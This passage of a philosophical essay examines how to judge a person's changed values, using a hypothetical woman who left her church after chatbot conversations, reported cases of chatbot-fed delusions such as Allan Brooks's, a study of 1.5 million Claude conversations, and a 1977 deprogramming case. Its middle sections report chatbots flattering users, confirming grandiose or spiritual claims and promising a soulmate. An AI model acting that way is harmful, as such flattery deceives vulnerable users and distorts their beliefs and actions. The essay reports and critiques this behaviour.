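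People might learn the value of an experience from others' testimony, without having the experience themselves. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they saw. It seems rational to look. In the vampire case, friends and relatives offer the same kind of evidence, and a survey of converts could offer it for a religion. Paul accepts that such evidence can make a choice rational, but she thinks the choice would be inauthentic because the person would be relying on other people's valuations instead of their own. She makes an exception where the science is very clear, so a person can authentically refuse heroin without trying it.

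Statistics are also hard to apply to oneself, as Sarah Moss illustrates with childbirth. If half of all mothers call the experience miraculous, a pregnant woman might put her own chance at 50%. But if only 10% of those who decline an epidural say so, and she may decline one, the 50% figure doesn't apply to her. With transformative experiences, people often can't tell which group they belong to. Travis told CNN that an awakening was safe for him but could break someone less grounded, which assumes he knew which group he was in.

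There is some evidence against Paul's claim about prediction. Villiger cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. Yoaav Isaacs argues that such choices pose no special difficulty for standard decision theory, because it requires people only to act on their present preferences, however uncertain they are. These replies are more useful to someone deciding whether to change than to Ruth and Anne, who can see roughly how Ruth feels but disagree about whether her present preferences should settle the matter.

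### Giving each self a weight

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child and then wrote a book about choices of this kind. As he explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he proposed in the book that he should choose as if he were a group of selves with different values. Each self scores an outcome, each score gets a weight, and the person should act on the weighted total.

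Suppose that the earlier and later Ruth would score her two possible lives as follows.

| | Staying the same | Changing |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | 70 | 40 |
| Later self | 30 | 80 |

Let the earlier self have weight *w*, a number between 0 and 1, and the later self the remaining 1 − *w*. If both selves score both lives, then:

- Staying is worth 70*w* + 30(1 − *w*), which is 30 + 40*w*.
- Changing is worth 40*w* + 80(1 − *w*), which is 80 − 40*w*.

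If *w* is the weight given to the earlier self's judgment, changing scores 50 − 80*w* points higher than not changing. With equal weights, the difference is 10 points. Changing scores higher only if *w* is below 0.625, so it can do so even when the earlier self has somewhat more than half the weight.

Pettigrew's own rule, in *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), gives a different threshold because it counts a self's scores only for outcomes in which that self exists. If Ruth had never changed, the later Ruth would never have existed, so staying is worth 70 whatever the weights are. Changing is still worth 80 − 40*w*, so it is now better only if *w* is below 0.25.

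One of Pettigrew's examples shows why he might exclude selves who would never exist. A child-free person values being a parent at 128 and staying child-free at 120. If they had a child, they would value parenthood at only 12 and their old life at 8. They would prefer parenthood both before and after having a child, but it would take them from a life they value highly to one they value very little. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight, Pettigrew's rule gives 99 for parenthood and 120 for staying child-free, which seems right. If both selves scored both lives, staying child-free would fall to 92 and parenthood would win, because the rule would count the low score from a parent who would never exist if the person stayed child-free.

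The later Ruth's score of 30 is still useful because it measures how good her old life would be for her if she returned to it with her present values. If her sister Anne got her back to church without changing her mind, that life would be worth 30 to her, not the 70 it would have been worth to the earlier Ruth. So reversing the change might be a mistake even if the change itself was one.

### What could fix the weights

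Under Pettigrew's theory, a person must give each of their selves at least some weight, unless a self has values that the person now finds morally abhorrent. Someone who has come to think that eating meat is deeply wrong may ignore the self who enjoyed it. A past self who made sacrifices for the present one may deserve extra weight, and so may a future self whom the decision will affect especially heavily. Beyond these obligations, the person is free to favour selves in whom they recognise themselves, or to divide the weight as equally as they can.

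Equal division doesn't settle Ruth's case. Suppose she became an adult at eighteen and will live to eighty-four. She held her old values for 26 adult years and will hold the new ones for about 40, so if each year counts equally, *w* is about 0.39. When both selves score both lives, the change comes out ahead by about 18 points. Under Pettigrew's rule, it loses 64 to 70. Even if Ruth and Anne agreed on every score and weight, the verdict would still depend on whether a self may score a life in which she would not have existed.

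The selves may also set the weights differently. If the earlier and later Ruth each scored both lives and gave her own scores three quarters of the weight, the earlier Ruth would find the change worse by 10 points and the later Ruth would find it better by 30. The change would then fail Pettigrew's test, which lets a government steer someone into such a change only if the weighted totals favour it both beforehand and afterwards.

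An earlier self might want its judgment to be binding, not just given some weight. Derek Parfit described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears that it will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, "I want you to think that I cease to exist". Ruth at nineteen might have said something similar about her faith. But if such declarations were binding, what someone believed in their most fervent year could govern the rest of their life. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) discusses plans that bind people in this way and doubts that "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control.

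The scores are also open to dispute. In standard decision theory, utilities represent which outcomes a person prefers and how the gaps between outcomes compare, but their units and zero point are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling both of the later Ruth's scores, to 60 and 160, would leave her preferences unchanged but raise the threshold under Pettigrew's rule from 0.25 to 0.75. If both selves scored both lives, the same doubling would raise the threshold from 0.625 to about 0.77. Adding 20 points to each of the later Ruth's original scores would also leave her preferences unchanged but raise Pettigrew's threshold to 0.5.

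The weighting therefore needs a scale that the two selves share. Something that the change left alone might provide one. If Ruth dreads toothache exactly as much as before, the badness of a toothache could serve as a common unit. Pettigrew has proposed a method of matching the scales, but the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) reports Isaacs's objection that averaging across different utility functions is mathematically ill defined, and Paul's that the old and new preferences are incommensurable. Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. Yet if the two selves' scales can't be compared at all, it is hard to see how anyone could take future preferences into account, even when saving for retirement.

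Some philosophers try to avoid assigning weights to the earlier and later selves by finding a preference that never changed. Pettigrew gives the example of a person who loves rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety, but wanted physical pleasure all along. Ruth may likewise have always wanted peace of mind and found a better way to get it. But if she wanted God's forgiveness, feeling calm because she no longer believes she needs it doesn't satisfy that wish. Another suggestion is to ask which values she would prefer to have, but that preference probably changed too.

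### Being glad afterwards

Ruth might find this arithmetic irrelevant, since she is glad that she changed. Princeton philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued that the forward-looking version of that thought, "I'll be glad I did it", can be true and still give no reason to act.

Expecting to be glad you did something is often a good reason to do it. Pettigrew, who discusses Harman's argument, describes someone who leaves the sofa on a cold night to go for a run because they will be glad they did. He then adapts one of Harman's examples. Deborah wants a baby and has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, without that risk. She ought to wait, even though if she conceives now she will come to love that child, wouldn't exchange them for any other, and so will be glad she didn't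 wait.

Deborah's gladness would be reasonable, because parents have good reason to be glad that their children exist. But it would come from an attachment her decision created, and wouldn't show that she had decided well. The runner's gladness probably rests on things they cared about before they started running, such as being fit. If the earlier Ruth already wanted to drink less, her relief at drinking less is like the runner's gladness, and both selves can count it as a gain. Her gladness at no longer believing in a record of sins is more like Deborah's, because she would have had no reason for it before she changed her mind.

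If Ruth had stayed in her church, she might also have been glad that she was never tempted away. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge, an influence on someone's choice that leaves all the options open, is acceptable if it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that this test gives no single answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they went. They suggest that comparing welfare directly may sometimes settle such cases, but this would have to overcome the same doubts about comparing scales.

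### Contentment that outsiders distrust

People can also become content with a bad situation because they see no way out of it. Philosophers call the resulting wishes adaptive preferences. Jon Elster modeled them on the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he described this as a process that happens without the person's awareness, and contrasted it with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. He also thought such a preference tends to reverse when the option becomes available again, while one learned from experience tends to last.

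Ruth may say that she doesn't miss the Sunday lunches because she has outgrown them, or because she assumes Anne no longer wants her there. Anne could test this by inviting her and promising not to mention church. If Ruth came gladly, her indifference would look like sour grapes. If she enjoyed two or three such lunches and still preferred her quiet Sundays, it would look more like something she had learned about herself.

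Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), wrote about Indian women who had put up with violent husbands or unequal pay, partly because they thought such things were a woman's lot. A government that only asked whether these women were satisfied might conclude that they needed nothing. Nussbaum therefore measures how people are doing against a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, whether or not they ask for them. The list includes bodily safety and taking part in political life.

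Serene Khader worried that outsiders would use the idea of adaptive preferences to treat poor women as if they couldn't think for themselves. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she reserves the term for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably revise in better ones. Someone can have such a preference and still reason well, so outsiders should work out with her what to change. By Khader's standard, Ruth's belief in a universal consciousness is probably not adaptive, since people can flourish while holding it, though growing isolation would be a better candidate.

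Many disabled people say that their lives are good and that they wouldn't want to lose their disabilities, but others often discount this as adaptation. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes argues that this explanation works only if we already assume that disability is bad for people, which is what these disabled people question. She doesn't deny that people sometimes adapt to things that harm them.

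Outsiders seem to misjudge life with illness or disability. Villiger quotes a finding that people with conditions from paraplegia to kidney failure rate their well-being higher than healthy people rate theirs when imagining those conditions. Healthy people may lack imagination, or people with the conditions may have changed their standards for rating their lives. We can't tell which from the ratings alone.

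Anne should take Barnes's point seriously. If her only evidence that Ruth's calm is false is that nobody could be truly content outside the church, she is assuming what she needs to show. Ruth could make the same mistake by dismissing Anne's faith as contentment that comes from never having tried anything else. Either sister would do better to point to something the other also considers a loss.

### When nobody chose the change

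In Paul's example, a person chooses to become a vampire. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, argue that most transformative experiences are not chosen, because illness, accidents and other people shape lives at least as much as decisions do. They point out that even in *Dracula*, Lucy Westenra becomes a vampire because one attacks her.

Their example of a nonvoluntary change is the writer Primo Levi, whom the Nazis sent to Auschwitz. For an involuntary one, they imagine someone who runs into the road to save a child and is hit by a car, which leaves them unable to walk. This change is involuntary because the rescuer chose to save the child but didn't choose to become disabled.

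Ruth's change was involuntary, at least at first. She chose to ask about guilt but did not intend to lose her religion. She lost it so gradually that there may have been no evening when she could have seen what was happening and stopped.

Ruth never decided whether to be transformed, so Paul's original question about whether such a decision can be rational doesn't apply to her. Paul's answer doesn't apply either, because it depends on someone choosing to find out who they would become and accepting that the result might be bad. The earlier Ruth also never considered how much weight her future values should have, so there may be no fact about what *w* was for her.

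Later approval also counts for less in such cases. Levi wrote that his past, taken as a whole, had made him "richer and surer", but that doesn't show that his captors did him a favour or that anyone should have let them go ahead. Even if Lucy had turned out as happy as Paul's volunteers, she could still have objected to the attack. A chatbot's replies to a question are nothing like a deportation, and Ruth could have closed the laptop. But she too can approve of the result and object to how it came about, for example because she had no warning that the replies might tend to agree with her.

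Carel and Kidd also describe changes that are good in one respect and bad in another. After religious experiences late in life, Thomas Aquinas called his great works of theology "straw", and Blaise Pascal turned away from his mathematics and science. Both thought they had gained far more than they lost. Someone who valued their earlier work could agree that they were happier and still count the books they never wrote as a loss.

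### Values that came from the change itself

Ruth judges the conversations by values that the conversations helped to give her. An example from Pettigrew makes this look like a serious problem. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man who is firmly against having children into adopting a child. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he says he is glad. The intervention passes the test of making him better off as judged by himself, yet the government seems to have violated his autonomy.

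The fact that a person's new values came from the change isn't enough to disqualify their judgment. Parents' love for their child also comes from a change, becoming a parent, and nobody tells them to disregard it. Ruth's earlier values came from outside her too, since she learned them in a Baptist church, so if an outside origin disqualified a judge, neither the earlier nor the later Ruth could judge anything.

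Many liberals therefore ask only that people endorse their values after reflecting on them and on how they acquired them. The adoptive father may meet that condition. Pettigrew, discussing a similar nudge, concludes that it is wrong because of who did the influencing. In his view, a government abuses its power when it shapes its citizens' aims, as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. He extends the point to any actor with very significant power over someone's life, which might include a company whose chatbot a person consults every night. On this view, the father's life may have improved, but his being glad of the change would not justify what the government did.

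How much others can learn from Ruth's gladness also depends on where her values came from. Suppose Anne thinks the change was equally likely to have been good or bad for her sister. If 90% of people are glad after a good change and 30% after a bad one, then hearing that Ruth is glad should raise Anne's estimate that the change was good to 75%. If the process leaves 95% of people glad after a good change and 90% after a bad one, the same news should raise it only to about 51%. Similarly, if the bite itself makes people love being vampires, one vampire's happiness is weak evidence that the change was good, and the happiness of a thousand more adds little.

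A chatbot that agrees with nearly everything could have a similar but weaker effect. Leuenberger, in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, observes that an AI companion has access only to what the user shares and can't watch how they behave or ask anyone else. Its agreeableness can reinforce their point of view and encourage self-delusion. She also thinks such conversations can help people reflect and uncover inconsistencies and self-deception, much as keeping a diary might. Ruth's log may show which of these happened. Her gladness would count for more if the replies had sometimes challenged her and led her to change course.

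A desire theorist who counts only present desires would object that Ruth's gladness isn't evidence of anything further. On this view, she is well off because she is getting what she now wants, wherever those wants came from. This position is consistent, but it applies equally to the man whom the government manipulated, and it would have applied to Ruth if the same evenings had made her a contented fanatic. Anyone who finds that hard to accept needs a standard besides her present approval. The least contentious one would draw on things that both the earlier and later Ruth care about, such as her drinking, her sleep and perhaps her sister.

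## Users who change their minds again: Allan Brooks and 1.5 million Claude conversations

Ruth is glad that she changed, but she may not stay glad. If she gives up her belief in a universal consciousness next year, there will be a third Ruth, who has left both the church and the outlook that replaced it. She might seem the best judge of the three because she will have lived with both sets of beliefs, but by then she will have new values of her own. Something similar has already happened to some people who came to believe extraordinary things while using ChatGPT, then stopped believing them and talked about it publicly.

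### Allan Brooks's discovery

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for a couple of years before May 2025, mostly for small things. According to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he once asked whether his dog would die after eating shepherd's pie. Then his son wanted a simple explanation of pi, so Brooks asked ChatGPT for one. The conversation moved to number theory, physics and the nature of reality, and ChatGPT began describing him as the creator of a new mathematical framework. When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that he had a unique perspective. Eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he was crazy. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* quotes the reply, which compared him to people whose questions "stretch the edges of human understanding".

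Brooks came to believe that the mathematics could break encryption, that he had uncovered a message from aliens, and that the work had made ChatGPT sentient. He tried to warn the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Nobody replied, and he started to doubt the claims. He took them to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which eventually answered that they were impossible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it agreed that none of it was real.

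Brooks's episode lasted three weeks according to Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions* and 30 days according to The Hustle. That is probably too short to call a worldview change, but it governed most of what he did while it lasted. He stopped eating, his work suffered and he spent less time with his sons. Afterwards he felt ashamed, and he told NPR it was the most traumatic thing in his life. He says he had no history of mental health problems, and he is now in therapy.

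Brooks can say he was wrong with more authority than a third Ruth could, because whether his mathematics breaks encryption doesn't depend on anyone's values. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes the framework as real mathematics mixed with AI-generated junk. Brooks also didn't need new values to reject it. In May he wanted to have made a real discovery, so even when he was most convinced, proof that he hadn't would have given him reason to stop. Anne has no such proof to offer Ruth.

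Brooks has weaker evidence for why it happened. By his account, when he demanded an explanation, ChatGPT replied that keeping the user engaged was its top priority. But a chatbot that tends to agree with its user will also tend to agree when that user is furious, so this reply is no better evidence than its replies about encryption.

### The support group

Brooks then helped found a support group that is now part of the Human Line Project. Etienne Brisson, a young entrepreneur from Quebec, started the project after his uncle came to believe that a chatbot companion was capable of love and spent weeks in a psychiatric hospital. The group began as four people talking on Reddit. By late 2025 it had nearly 200 members, including relatives and a few researchers and clinicians. In June 2026 CBS News counted more than 300 people across the group and a companion group for friends and family. The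 Hustle reports about 400 members and four online meetings a week, which draw about 20 people in total. Brisson hired Brooks as the project's first employee.

Moderators interview applicants by video before letting them in, because people who were still convinced used to join and argue that their discoveries were real. New members introduce themselves and read what others have written. These accounts can be powerful evidence, because a man whose chatbot told him that he alone can save the world may find that other people's chatbots told them the same. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer in Ohio, had spent six months on what he believed was a way to teach AI empathy. He began to doubt it when he saw Brooks on television and noticed how similar their chatbots' replies were. Some members relapse, and Brooks says they often come back within a week or so.

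Brooks told NPR that he values the things humans do more than ever. He also has a job, a cause and the company of people who know what he went through. These are real gains, so the outcome is mixed, but they don't count in favor of the belief, because they came from the people he met after giving it up. His job and his lawsuit against OpenAI both give him reasons to describe the episode as harmful, but he told his story to The New York Times before he had either, so they can't fully explain why he describes it that way.

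### James and Micky Small

James, who lives in upstate New York and uses his middle name in interviews, talked philosophy with ChatGPT until he believed it was alive. He spent $900 on computer equipment to free it from OpenAI. He was still planning to do this when he read about Brooks in the newspaper and recognised himself. He sent the article to friends, who had known only that he was excited about some AI project, and they told him how sorry they were. He now describes the episode much as people describe an addiction. He values the group because its members disagree with him and take time to answer.

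*ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026) tells the story of Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California who already believed in past lives. A ChatGPT persona named Solara told her that a soulmate from 87 previous lives would meet her on a beach on 27 April 2025. Small dressed up and waited in the cold until after sunset. The chatbot first apologised in its ordinary voice, then went back to being Solara and made excuses. Four weeks later she went to a Los Angeles bookshop to meet the same woman at 3:14 p.m., and she stopped believing when nobody came.

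Brooks calls what happened to him AI psychosis and has largely stopped using AI. Small prefers the word "spiral" and still uses chatbots, though she forces them back into "assistant mode" when she feels drawn in. She moderates the same group, where she tells people that what they experienced was real, meaning their feelings. She remembers a sense of purpose and companionship, and has concluded that she was partly "engaging with myself". After two failed appointments she stopped believing Solara's promises, but she kept her worldview, including her belief in past lives.

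All three agree that the chatbot's central claims were false, but they differ about what the time was worth. A hedonist would count the purpose Small felt as good for her. Someone persuaded by the experience machine argument might count it for much less, because it depended on a woman who didn't exist. Regret can also be mixed. Brisson says his uncle is ashamed and understands that the chatbot wasn't sentient, yet still seems to wish it had been. Dex, a moderator whose wife began using ChatGPT to communicate with what she believed were spirits, says relatives find it very hard to hear people who have recently stopped believing talk about their chatbots with reverence.

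People who have changed their minds again are not neutral judges either. Support group members learn a vocabulary from each other, and some compare recovery to leaving a cult. This may help them understand what happened, but it may also change how they remember it. Judges have faced the same difficulty when former converts testify about a religion.

The group can't show how many people eventually change their minds. Brisson and Brooks say it has most success with those who have already begun to doubt. Brooks receives as many emails from people who insist that he was never deluded and really was on to something as from people like Nicholls. Some beliefs are also easier to test than others. Small had a date and a place to check, and Brooks could ask a second chatbot about his mathematics. He finds spiritual beliefs much harder to argue with, and asked Harrison Dupré, "How can you tell someone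 that they're wrong?" Ruth could believe in a universal consciousness for fifty years without encountering a test like Small's, so Anne would learn very little from Ruth's continued belief about whether she was right.

### Measuring influence in 1.5 million conversations

Most people who join a support group have decided that something went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, most of them ordinary, from one week in December 2025. Sharma worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

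They call someone situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their values, or their actions don't fit those values. The researchers use "values" to mean deep guiding principles, which they believe each person has to discover for themselves. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead them to think the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above nature. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

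A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls both a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The potential for disempowerment exists even if the doctor never misuses that power.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, first removed conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as requests to fix code, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation's potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as emotional attachment to the AI. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. Models also grouped similar cases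 and summarised each group, so the researchers could see patterns without reading private messages.

To check the ratings, the team compared them with human labels for 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 matched the human label 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". The team had only a handful of confirmed examples for checking the signs of actual distortion in beliefs and actions, and none for value judgments. In a separate test, the smaller model wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

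| What Opus 4.5 found | Share of conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs of actually distorted actions | 0.018% | 270 |
| Signs of actually distorted value judgments | none found | 0 |

The 720 include conversations with only moderate potential, so dividing 720 by 1,140 doesn't give the share of conversations with severe potential that did damage. The rates also depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

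Claude distorted beliefs more often by agreeing with something the user already suspected than by inventing facts, which was rare. The user then built on the agreement, and the claims grew as the conversation went on. One group of severe cases involved people who thought they were prophets, chosen ones or spiritually awakened, and Claude's replies included words like "CONFIRMED". This seems similar to the way ChatGPT called Travis Tanner a spark bearer.

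### Why regret is a one-sided test

Some users had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude wrote or coached them on, and they often regretted it immediately. The summary of these cases includes remarks such as "it wasn't me". Some users who had adopted distorted beliefs had ended relationships, moved house or confronted people they suspected of conspiring against them, but most of them went on believing.

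Part of this contrast comes from the definitions. Sharma and colleagues counted an action as distorted only if the user took it because of the AI and then expressed regret or resentment, or recognised that it didn't reflect their own judgment. They didn't count a user who sent Claude's message and was delighted with the result, so we can't use the study to estimate what share of people regret sending such messages. For beliefs, the user had to have adopted something false or unfounded, with or without regret. The published summaries also cover only about 50 cases of each kind.

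Still, we should expect a contrast of this sort even with better definitions. Someone who sends an unwise message usually finds out soon, because the other person answers angrily or doesn't answer at all. Someone with a false belief may never get such a clear signal, and they can't regret the belief for being false while they still hold it. Brooks had to stop believing in his framework before he could regret having believed in it. Regret usually means that something went wrong, but if we use it to look for harm, we miss people who are still mistaken, because they show no more regret than people who were right.

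Regret can mislead as well. Someone who uses a message Claude drafted to leave a cruel partner may regret it that evening and be thankful a year later. If Ruth returns to her church and regrets her time outside it, her regret will come partly from values she has taken up again, just as Harman thought gladness could come from an attachment that the decision created.

Users' ratings have a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, about 80% of them positively. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions were rated positively more often than average. So were conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs, but those in which users regretted their actions were rated positively much less often. We should expect this if people rate a conversation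 by how it seems to them at the time, since someone who holds a false belief has no reason to mark down the reply that confirmed it. But these users never saw a more cautious reply, so we don't know that they would have liked it less. The researchers also acknowledge that people may simply want to defer to someone else.

The ratings matter beyond the study because developers train chatbots on people's preferences, often using a program called a preference model to predict which reply people would favor. The team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 prompts and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the team used a preference model to select among them. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the full set. On these artificial prompts, then, training on preferences would neither have made the problem much worse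 nor solved it.

### What one conversation leaves out

Sharma and colleagues could only examine each conversation in isolation. James's case suggests how much this can miss, because he realised his mistake while reading a newspaper and talked it over with friends by text. Unless he later told ChatGPT, his log would show him still planning a rescue. Small's log shows more because she confronted the chatbot after the bookshop, but it can't include what she thought of the episode months later. The researchers accept that users may feel regret without telling the AI, and they think the rates of actual distortion are probably higher than their figures.

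Later benefits are missing for the same reason. If Ruth had used Claude, a model analyzing her conversation from the third week might have found that the replies told her what to think and that she was grateful for them. That conversation couldn't have shown that she would be drinking far less by the eighth month, or that she would hardly see Anne.

It also had too little information to determine what she valued. Someone who wanted peace of mind might type the same few messages about guilt in one evening as someone who wanted God's forgiveness.

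Religious beliefs are a further problem because the model has to decide which are false. Its instructions were to use its best judgment of scientific and expert consensus, which works well enough for a claim about encryption. One example of severe distortion in the instructions is an AI that confirms a user's dead mother is sending messages and encourages the user to follow her financial advice. A member of a Spiritualist church might object to the financial advice but not find the messages strange. The instructions also class "you are literally communicating with a divine consciousness" as a claim about reality, and "your purpose is divinely ordained" as a value judgment. Anne would probably say that whether God has a purpose for Ruth is a matter of fact too. To classify Ruth's new belief as distorted, Opus 4.5 would have to treat a universal consciousness as unfounded, which raises the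 question of whether it would treat Anne's God the same way.

### Could a sincere convert pass?

Sharma and colleagues counted an actual distortion of value judgments only when a user adopted a value from the AI and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. This definition excludes users who remain content with the value they adopted. The team found no cases, but they warn against concluding that there weren't any.

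They also gave the model signs for telling values people have made their own from values the AI has imposed. People who have made a value their own argue with the AI, arrive at a view that fits their deeper commitments, and may feel clarity or relief. They say "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me". Signs of an imposed value include a hesitant "I guess you're right" that the person later takes back, or resentment at having let the AI judge for them.

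Arguing with a chatbot is a weak safeguard when it always has an answer. Brooks pointed out that he had no qualifications, and Small asked repeatedly whether what she was reading was true. The chatbot stood by its claims or made them more emphatically, and each objection it seemed to answer may have made the story more convincing. Under the researchers' instructions for factual beliefs, a user who asks "are you sure?" and then accepts bolder and bolder claims doesn't count as having pushed back effectively. An equivalent rule for values is harder to define, because giving way to a good argument is often right.

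If a chatbot tends to produce whatever fits with what someone already cares about, that fit is weak evidence that the change was good for them. Small wanted a wife and a career in television, and she already believed in past lives. Solara promised her a soulmate from a past life who would help her break into Hollywood. Relief is not much better evidence. Nicholls told CBS News that he had thought he was healing himself for the first time ever, but he later came to see those months as a delusion.

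The words people use to describe a change of mind may be the least reliable sign. An honest person who has lost an argument says "you convinced me", and a religious convert may credit God or a preacher. "I've decided" is easy to say, especially for someone whose sister has just accused her of letting a chatbot think for her.

So Ruth could pass every one of these tests. She might have argued with the chatbot for months, connected her new belief with doubts she'd held since childhood, felt enormous relief and said that she had made up her own mind. All of this could be true whether the chatbot had helped her to think or had agreed with her until she persuaded herself.

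Liberals who ask only that people endorse their values on reflection would see no problem here. Their view is consistent with the researchers' belief that people must discover their own values, and it protects contented people from a company's software telling them that they don't really care about what they think they care about. But it means the test can't detect Anne's greatest worry, that the chatbot may have changed her sister so thoroughly that Ruth has no complaint.

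It would help to examine the replies as well as Ruth's feelings about them, as the ratings of potential already do. Someone could rewrite her early questions to lean towards staying in the church, then put both versions to the same model several times. If it encouraged her doubts in one version and her faith in the other, its agreement was no evidence for either, however hard she had argued. If it raised the same difficulties both times, Anne would have more reason to trust her sister's conclusion. But the experiment needs the model Ruth used, which may no longer be available. Bond reports that OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model Small had been talking to, in February 2026.

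## Parents and adult converts in court: Katz v. Superior Court

Anne worries that a chatbot changed her sister so thoroughly that Ruth has no complaint. In 1977 the parents of five young adults took a similar worry to a court in San Francisco. Their children had joined the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in South Korea in 1954. Outsiders called its members Moonies. All five adult children were over 21 and wanted to stay. The parents asked a judge to make them conservators for thirty days so that they could have their children "deprogrammed". A conservator is someone a court puts in charge of another adult's property, personal life or both. Deprogrammers argued intensively with converts to make them give up their new beliefs, and often wouldn't let them leave until it was over.

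The church was unpopular. Eileen Barker (2018), a sociologist at the London School of Economics, describes in *The Unification Church* a survey from the late 1970s in which only 1% of about a thousand Americans admitted to admiring Moon. Of the 155 people they were asked about, only the killer Charles Manson did worse. Barker says parents couldn't understand why children with good prospects would spend long days raising money for Moon and marry strangers he had picked for them, so brainwashing seemed the only possible explanation.

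### The parents' case

The parents relied on a California law that let a judge appoint a conservator for an adult who was "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". Similar wording had been in state law since 1891, mainly to protect the property of people too old or ill to manage it, but the parents' lawyers applied it to beliefs. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), they argued that the church had worn its recruits down with hunger, lack of sleep, isolation, fear and guilt, as captors had done to American prisoners in the Korean War. They called this coercive persuasion, or brainwashing, and said that outside forces now determined what the five did. The parents sought conservatorships because brainwashing wasn't a crime.

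One father testified about his daughter Barbara Underwood, who was 25 and had been a member of the church for four years. He said she used to be curious about politics and ideas but now cared about almost nothing except the church, and that her voice had changed from hoarse to high-pitched. He agreed that she looked healthy. He had known her all her life, and he was probably right that her interests had narrowed. But his claim that her mind was controlled, like that of someone under hypnosis, was a theory about what had caused the change, and knowing her well didn't make him an expert on that.

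A psychiatrist and a psychologist examined the five for the parents, in interviews of about an hour and a quarter. The psychiatrist reported memory lapses, short attention spans, limited vocabularies and a fixed, childlike smile. He concluded that they had undergone coercive persuasion, but he accepted that Underwood wasn't psychotic and didn't fit any standard diagnosis. The psychologist thought the five drew pictures like those of former prisoners of war, but she too acknowledged that her findings weren't in the diagnostic manual. Some of these signs have more ordinary explanations. The five said they worked as much as twenty hours a day, which could harm anyone's memory and attention, and they had good reason to be guarded with doctors their parents had chosen.

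The converts called their own experts. Their psychiatrist said that coercive persuasion was only a speculative theory unless it involved drugs, hypnosis, captivity or some greater fear, and that what the five had been through was normal for religious devotion. Their psychologist gave the converts three tests that he said would have revealed symptoms like the prisoners', and found none. So the two sides' experts disagreed about whether the symptoms existed as well as what had caused them.

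After more than two weeks of hearings, the judge granted the conservatorships without saying which facts he thought the parents had proved. He said that he could see the love of a parent for a child, and that he didn't even have to go beyond that. Nobody had disputed that the parents loved their children. Their love was a reason to listen carefully to what they had noticed, but it couldn't show that a 25-year-old woman was unable to choose a religion.

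The law professor Richard Delgado made a stronger argument for intervention in an article that year. He argued that freedom of religion presupposes freedom of thought, so if a group has brainwashed someone, the Constitution has no free religious choice to protect. He proposed a form of soft paternalism in which hearings, held without the convert, would decide whether to confine that person for thirty days of deprogramming.

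Delgado's proposal works only if courts can tell which groups brainwash people. In *The Fact Pattern Behind the Deprogramming Controversy*, Dick Anthony (1980–81) objected that Delgado presented a minority view as scholarly consensus. Delgado cited almost nothing from reputable social science journals. His sources included a popular book by journalists, a book by an evangelical sociologist, and an article by a doctor whose son was a Hare Krishna devotee and had twice been kidnapped by deprogrammers. Anthony proposed voluntary counselling instead, in which members could discuss the new religions and their own reasons for joining.

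### What the appeal judges decided

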